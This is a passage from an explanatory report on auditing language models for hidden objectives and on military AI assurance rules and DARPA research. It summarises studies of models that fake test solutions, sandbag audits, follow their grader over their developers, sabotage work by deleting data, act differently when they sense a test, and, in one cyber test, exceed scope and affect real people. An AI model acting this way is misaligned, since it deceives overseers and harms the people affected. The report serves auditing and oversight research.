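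| Prefilling, with a helper | The auditor writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | The agent reads conversations that Petri has already held | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Software shifts the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another model that wrote a wide variety of prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the same three methods did no better than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although they had been important in the 2025 game, possibly because the AuditBench agent had no tool for searching the training data and could not trace a suspicious feature back to a document.

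The training method also made a large difference. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% of attempts on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training.

Good evidence didn't always lead to the right hypothesis. Some of the models faked solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming contest formats, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't test whether the model was faking solutions.

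Many of the AuditBench targets are also habits rather than objectives. An auditing agent that correctly reports that a model flatters users has not shown whether the model is trying to please them, score well with a grader or keep them talking.

Some of the planted behaviours may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and much more often than an unmodified model did. Seven passed, and the paper's new detection method worked on all of them. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not be much at fault, because the behaviour may rarely appear.

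Auditors can also wrongly flag harmless models. The 2025 game could not measure this error because its only model had a hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which auditors received five models and had to decide which ones were hiding their abilities during tests. At first, they classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, which had odd habits meant to distract them. When they were allowed to retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

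### Giving a model different beliefs about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Axel Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research created a language-model version of a flight on which the launcher leaves the convoy.

They wanted to know whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it expects its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, to reward. The two usually coincide. Højmark and colleagues separated them as follows:

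1. They generated two sets of fictional documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models respond, so the copies could not simply imitate a described behaviour.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

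If f is a behaviour, such as breaking a promise to finish a task, the result is

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership does not) − R(leadership wants f, grader does not)

where R is the share of runs in which the model does f. A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader. A model that serves its developers should produce a negative one.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish the job only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

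To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. Describing only one party's preference had not worked, because the models treated it as the other parties' preference too.

The researchers used training to change the models' beliefs because a capable model may recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. One model identified such a statement as a trap and sided with the leadership. Written reasoning does not reliably reveal such motives, so comparing actions gives stronger evidence.

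The result applies only to the kinds of task the researchers tested. It does not show whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal. To use the method, an auditor must already suspect a particular rival objective and have permission to retrain copies of the model.

### Audits of models before release

Anthropic audits its new Claude models and publishes the results in system cards, the reports released with them. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the procedure for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user and simulates the results of the target model's actions, and a separate model scores the target on roughly 30 aspects of its behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also experimented with sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability tools.

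The scores have not improved steadily. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 had regressed slightly and rated its alignment risk as low rather than very low. In November, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk from the next version was still low.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this kind of audit. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, but the agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The test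 was easy because none of the three saboteurs had learned to hide its sabotage.

A broad audit may also miss what a model does in a particular setting. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. In August, AISI reported on a test in which it had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic then examined those runs for evidence about the model's alignment, so an audit can also follow an incident.

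Outside auditors often see less than the developer does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

### What a clean audit leaves open

Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors look for a hidden objective and fail to find one, this "will provide some assurance". The amount of assurance depends on how often the auditors find a hidden objective when there is one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and its auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch 42% of hidden objectives, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 6%. To lower it below 1%, they would have to catch about 91%.

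Nobody knows how often audits catch hidden objectives that arise on their own. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues point out that a team trying to fool auditors may produce models that are harder to catch than accidental cases. The o3 experiment is valuable here because the tendency it studied, following the grader, arose during training for other purposes.

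Models may also recognise an audit and behave differently. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and code to work with. The average score on a measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring.

Results for the newest models are less reassuring. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

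Anthropic examines its models' internals for awareness of being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the analysis linked this awareness to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that this does not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it behaved better, the audit's scores are too optimistic.

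### How an audit differs from an operator's explanation

| | Operator's explanation | Audit for hidden objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Someone deciding whether to act on an output | Developers, testers or outside evaluators |
| When | During a mission or in a review afterwards | Before release, or after an incident |
| With what access | The output and whatever the display provides | Ideally the internals, the training data and permission to retrain copies |
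| Against which rival hypotheses | This output is right, or it is wrong | The system has the intended objective, or a different one |
| How success is scored | The operator accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice | The auditors identify the objective and do not accuse harmless systems |

The auditors' tools would not be enough for operators to audit a model themselves. AISI's auditors had 240 person-hours to examine five models and still got most of them wrong. Audits also would not replace the operator's display, because they don't show whether a particular output is right.

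Audits are harder to score outside an auditing game because there is no planted objective to compare with the auditors' answer. Developers partly rely on other models as judges. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that these judges come largely from the same model family as the target, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Passing audit findings to operators

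No published experiment seems to have tested whether operators can use an audit's findings. The auditing games show that a finding can easily get lost before it reaches the people who need it. In the sabotage game, summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. But the overall report left out clear examples for two of the three saboteurs, and their average scores were similar to those of the harmless models, so a commander who received only the report would have approved both.

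Technical evidence can also be hard to act on. Taylor and colleagues required auditors to support each accusation with evidence a referee could understand. Measurements of the models' internal states correctly pointed to one model that was hiding its abilities, but the auditors found the measurements hard to interpret and trust.

The human auditor in the sabotage game reported a probability of over 97% for the saboteurs and recommended trying hard to block their broad deployment. This kind of statement is more useful because a commander can act on it without understanding a sparse autoencoder. The verdict on the harmless models, a probability below 50% with some warning signs, would be much harder to use because it requires more investigation, which an operator in the field cannot carry out.

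Audit findings are easiest to pass on to operators when the behavior depends on something they can see. If a crew knows that a drone stays with the trucks when the launcher leaves, they can watch for that and take manual control. But if a model cuts corners when it predicts that no grader will notice, the crew can't observe that prediction. That finding should go to whoever decides whether to field the system, who can restrict its tasks, add independent checks or reject it.

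A clean audit result also needs careful wording. The West Point cadets were more willing to change their answers in response to a source described as extensively tested, and a label such as "audited: no hidden objective found" might have a similar effect, even if the audit would have missed most hidden objectives. A more useful notice would state the model version, the objectives and conditions tested, and the auditors' success rate at finding objectives planted in models.

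## What defence rules and DARPA's current research ask for

A crew will get a notice like that only if a rule or contract requires someone to write it. Rules for military AI can call for reliable performance, for an operator who understands the system, or for evidence about what the system is trying to achieve. The current rules cover performance in detail, understanding in less detail, and objectives hardly at all.

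### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the convoy-following surveillance drone unless the drone were part of a weapon system.

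Most of the directive concerns performance. Testers must verify and validate a weapon's hardware and software and try the weapon in realistic conditions, to give "sufficient confidence" that it will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent. A few types are exempt, such as supervised defences against incoming attacks. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets can require a fresh review, which is useful because a wrong objective may become apparent only when conditions change.

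The directive mentions operators mainly in its rules on interfaces. A trained operator must be able to tell easily what the system will do and what the operator has to do, see the system's status, and know how to switch its functions on and off. An interface could meet these requirements without giving a reason for any output. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This wording requires that personnel be able to explain the technology, so an engineer who can account for the training data might satisfy it even if the weapon never gave its operator a reason for its outputs.

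The directive comes closest to addressing hidden objectives when it requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". A determined tester could use those words to justify a search for wrong objectives, but the directive doesn't describe such a search. Its definition of failure is also broad enough to cover wrong objectives, since it includes an inability to "perform as intended or designed". A drone that follows convoys earns the reward its developer wrote, so in a sense it performs as designed but not as intended. The directive lists causes of failure ranging from coding errors to jamming and decoys. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention goals learned in training.

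NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. That is largely fair. The directive requires rigorous testing of AI capabilities but leaves the methods to guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week that it was close. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

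The directive does not clearly cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets but fires nothing. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande at CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets by directing other weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate bill would require monitoring data and records of target-selection logic, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Such records are easy to imagine for hand-written rules, but for a trained network they might contain only inputs, outputs and an explanation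 that may not reflect how the network selected the target.

### Steerability and "any lawful use"

Trump ordered the update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. The new memorandum's assurance pillar, one of four, requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

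The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape how a system behaves internally so that it pursues chosen objectives. Unlike the directive, it therefore connects assurance with a system's objectives. But being able to shape a system doesn't show how the system turned out. The drone's developer shaped its behaviour through training and still ended up with a drone that follows convoys. The memorandum's definition of controllability covers monitoring and correcting a system's operation and outcomes, but this would help only once somebody recognised that an outcome was wrong.

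The public text of the memorandum does not mention explanation or interpretability. It relies heavily on testing, and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It also calls for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI. These methods, or the promised classified annex, could contain more about objectives.

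The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is mainly about adopting AI faster. Arms Control Today reports an order to make vendors accept that the military may deploy their models for "any lawful use". This requirement determines who decides what a model is used for, but it gives a commander no evidence that the model is reliable, that its operators understand it, or that it pursues the objective they intend.

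### Britain, NATO and the measurement of trust

Britain's main policy document is Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. The Cove, an Australian Army website, sums up the publication's standard as "appropriate human oversight". The publication puts into practice ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One principle requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways of achieving it. Another requires systems to be demonstrably reliable. The British principles are closer than the American directive to the idea behind DARPA's Explainable AI programme, because they cover outputs as well as technology.

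NATO adopted its AI principles in 2021 and revised them in 2024. Under the explainability and traceability principle, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, partly through verification and validation. The reliability principle closely follows the Pentagon's in calling for testing and assurance within well-defined uses. The Cove also quotes NATO's requirement that "clear human responsibility shall apply", although a named person can be responsible for a drone without having any way to find out what it follows.

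| Document | Reliable performance | People who understand | Evidence of what the system pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic trials and senior review | Clear interfaces, and staff who can explain the technology | Only an analysis of "emergent behavior" |
| NSPM-11 | Standard test methods | Training in AI's capabilities and limits | An ability to steer towards objectives, with no stated check on the result |
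| Britain's principles | Demonstrable reliability | Understanding of systems and outputs, built into the design | Nothing specific |
| NATO's principles | Testing within defined uses | Understandable and transparent applications | Nothing specific |

Principles like these don't specify how to measure understanding or trust. In 2023, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon's research and engineering office set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to work on this. To measure calibration, testers need to know how often the system is right and how often its users rely on it in each condition. A questionnaire about trust doesn't measure either. If a system is right about 60% of the time in snow and a crew accepts 90% of its answers in those conditions, the crew trusts it too much.

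### The case for relying on tests

Some people argue that assurance should come from realistic tests and that explanations are optional. The most outspoken of them work on medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors rightly use treatments whose mechanism nobody understands if trials have shown that they work, and that medical AI should meet the same standard. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam recommended thorough validation over explanations of individual decisions.

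The 2023 defence directive also emphasises trials, which it specifies at length, and mentions explanation only once. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, likewise emphasise evaluation. They want the military to try out autonomous systems in its own exercises now and analyse each mission systematically afterwards, so that the force learns how the systems behave and where they fail. They argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is already learning from systems in combat. However, they also recommend tools that trace how a model reached a decision.

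The argument has considerable force. A trial measures what a commander cares about, whereas an explanation is indirect evidence and may not reflect how the system reached its output. A test record is also easy to use, as the West Point cadets showed when they took more notice of a source described as extensively tested.

Its main difficulty is the number of trials. If a system fails on a share p of missions, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%:

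(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

About 300 flights without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 1%, and about 30,000 would rule out one in 10,000. A new version of the system could require repeating the whole series, and the White House wants agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly.

These figures also hold only if the trials resemble the missions. If every test flight has the launcher in a convoy, 30,000 successes put no limit on how often the drone will fail with a lone launcher. A handful of flights with lone launchers would probably expose the problem, but testers have to think of flying them. An odd saliency map or an audit finding can give them the idea, so evidence about a system's objective can greatly reduce the number of test flights needed. A new drug can also fail in patients unlike those in the trial, but it doesn't pose quite the same problem, because it doesn't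 choose actions in pursuit of a goal.

### What AI Forge means by operational interpretability

DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the AI Forge research programme on 1 June 2026 with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its founding report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The report sets 15 research challenges, five each in interpretability, control and robustness against attack.

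The interpretability part aims to move from explanations in routine settings to "operational interpretability". It calls for methods that suit particular user roles, can be verified, and work on a mission. Researchers must measure the methods' effectiveness with benchmarks that reflect real missions. The methods should help personnel understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty and anticipate its failures.

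DARPA's current research resembles its earlier programme, but the standard of evidence is higher. DARPA now objects that many interpretability methods show only that a feature correlates with a decision. It calls for testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress.

Suppose researchers claim that one group of neurons in the drone's network detects lines of trucks and causes its turns. They can silence the group to check whether the drone stops following convoys, and activate it over an empty road to check whether the drone turns as if trucks were there. If both predictions hold, the researchers have good reason to expect trouble when a launcher leaves its convoy. A saliency map of a single turn gives no such prediction to check. Such causal tests could therefore provide evidence about a learned objective, as long as the researchers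 also check the mechanism in situations where the rival objectives lead to different behaviour.

The report describes existing work on causal interpretability as promising academic proofs of concept, so operators won't have reliable tools of this kind soon. It expresses the hope that operators will eventually predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour. That is ambitious, given that professional auditors at Britain's AI Security Institute took a long time and still reached mostly wrong verdicts. For operators to do this, either the tools must become much faster or the term "operator" must include specialists who work away from the mission.

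DARPA also wants to automate explanation, because experts can't analyse every new model by hand. It warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead to "a dangerous sense of over-trust". It therefore requires continuous verification, so that helpful explanations do not become a means of deception or a new source of error. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals had invited researchers to generate plausible stories about a system's reasoning, but the agency now treats such stories as a hazard if they are unverified.

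Judging explanations by users' ratings would reward the stories the report warns about. The report does not rule out ratings or any other measure, so much will depend on the benchmarks researchers propose.

### Goals and long missions

One challenge in the interpretability part concerns agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by planning, using tools and updating a memory. DARPA wants operators to be able to trace how an agent forms goals, and to ask why it "took this sequence of actions" instead of why it produced one output. The report's part on control contains most of its discussion of how learned goals can diverge from operators' intent, and also mentions goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation.

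That division of labour may leave a gap. In the challenge on agents, when a monitor detects a deviation from intended behaviour, interpretability tools are supposed to produce testable hypotheses about its origin. A drone that competently follows the wrong thing won't trigger the monitor until the launcher and the convoy separate. Nothing in the report prevents researchers from starting earlier, for instance by predicting what an agent would do in situations it hasn't met.

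Another challenge concerns failures that appear only after many steps. An agent might misread a report on Monday, save the wrong conclusion to memory and act on it on Thursday. An explanation of Thursday's action could be faithful and still leave out the original mistake. DARPA wants monitoring and verifiable records that would let investigators trace such a failure to its cause, even if they can't see inside the model.

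AI Forge argues that today's static benchmarks do not credibly predict performance in the field, partly because capable agents may learn that they are being tested. It proposes testing systems in scenarios that change suddenly, disrupting them deliberately, and having teams probe for deception and "goal drift". The results would become evidence in a broader assurance case, together with interpretability, monitoring and containment, so no single method would have to prove everything. This is close to the safety engineers' approach.

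### The second cycle and the first awards

DARPA intends to revise the list of challenges every six months. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's platform, outlines the second cycle on its page *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. This cycle adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which concerns whether researchers can "justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change". One of the area's two challenges is to maintain "defensible mission assurance over time". The other, on checking scientific results that exceed human expertise, continues a challenge that the first report placed under interpretability.

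The new area's wording is a welcome change because justified trust, unlike calibrated trust, depends on evidence that somebody else can examine. The wording also ties that evidence to a particular mission, as safety cases do. The outline doesn't specify what evidence would justify trust, or whether that evidence must address learned goals.

Interpretability has become narrower in the second cycle, where its two challenges are to predict emerging failures and establish their causes. The control area includes verifying that a system remains steerable as objectives and conditions change. If the funded projects follow this pattern, evidence about the goals a system pursues will come more from work on control than on explanation.

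It is too early to judge results. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. DARPA had received nearly 130 responses to its initial request for information. Universities in the first cycle could each submit one proposal on one challenge, for a 12-month project costing at most $1.5 million, according to the same page. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, another page on the same platform, the first cycle had closed to applicants and the organisers planned to publish the next schedule on 23 October.

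### CLARA's verifiable reasoning

Another DARPA programme, CLARA, tries to avoid part of the problem by combining machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, DARPA wants this combination because machine learning alone is difficult to explain and verify, which slows its adoption in critical military uses. Participants are to produce open-source software.

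A drone built this way might use a neural network to label vehicles and a written rule, such as "keep the nearest launcher in view", to choose which one to follow. Anyone could read the objective in the rule, and software could prove that the drone's choices are consistent with the rule, given the labels. If the launcher left the convoy, the drone would follow the launcher, provided the network labelled it correctly.

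That condition matters because the network still learns from examples. If it saw launchers only in convoys, it might label the biggest vehicle in any line of trucks as a launcher and miss one standing alone. The proof would still be valid, but the drone would follow the wrong vehicle. However, the fault would now be in a classifier, so testers could look for it by showing the network lone launchers and using tools like those that exposed the classifier that relied on snow. The approach is harder to apply to a language model that plans a long task, because developers can't easily write everything the model needs to know as rules.

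### Who can look inside a purchased model

Only someone with access to a model's internals can test causal claims about them, but armed forces increasingly buy models from commercial developers. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Running a model on a government network doesn't in itself entitle the government to examine the model's parameters or training data.

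In NSPM-11, the White House requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system that troops depend on or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with assurance, because an audit of one version loses much of its value if the supplier changes the model. But the public text gives the government no right to inspect the systems it has bought.

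The Pentagon has fought harder over how it may use models. In February and March 2026, it took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon could presumably also use its leverage to negotiate for access to a model's internals, although developers would worry about secrecy and theft.

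Without such access, a military can still test a model's behaviour in its own scenarios. This is worth doing, but in the 2025 auditing game, the only team limited to sending the model messages failed to find its hidden objective. The military can also rely on the developer's audit. That audit may be thorough, but it covers only the developer's version of the model and the settings its auditors thought of. If a ministry then trains the model further on its own data, the earlier audit no longer fully applies, but the ministry can search that data for gaps, such as launchers that appear only in convoys.

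Models with published parameters are another option, and NSPM-11 allows agencies to adapt open-source technology. Testers could examine such a model's internals and retrain copies without asking the supplier. However, they would often still lack the original training data, which is needed for two of the most useful kinds of audit evidence, planted documents and missing scenarios.

AI Forge offers researchers a partial answer. NSF describes it as a forum that connects academics with the computing power and models of leading companies. In the first cycle, researchers had access through cloud services rather than on their universities' own machines, so work on a closed model's internals would depend on what its supplier allowed. The challenge on long-running failures avoids this dependence by assuming no access to internals, so it is the most directly relevant to a military that rents its models.

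American law does not specify the terms of access. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. According to the Institute for Law & AI, however, the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the models it uses and guidelines for buying future ones. The purchasing guidelines could require suppliers to let government testers examine a model's internals under supervision, or at least to provide audit results for the exact version they deliver.
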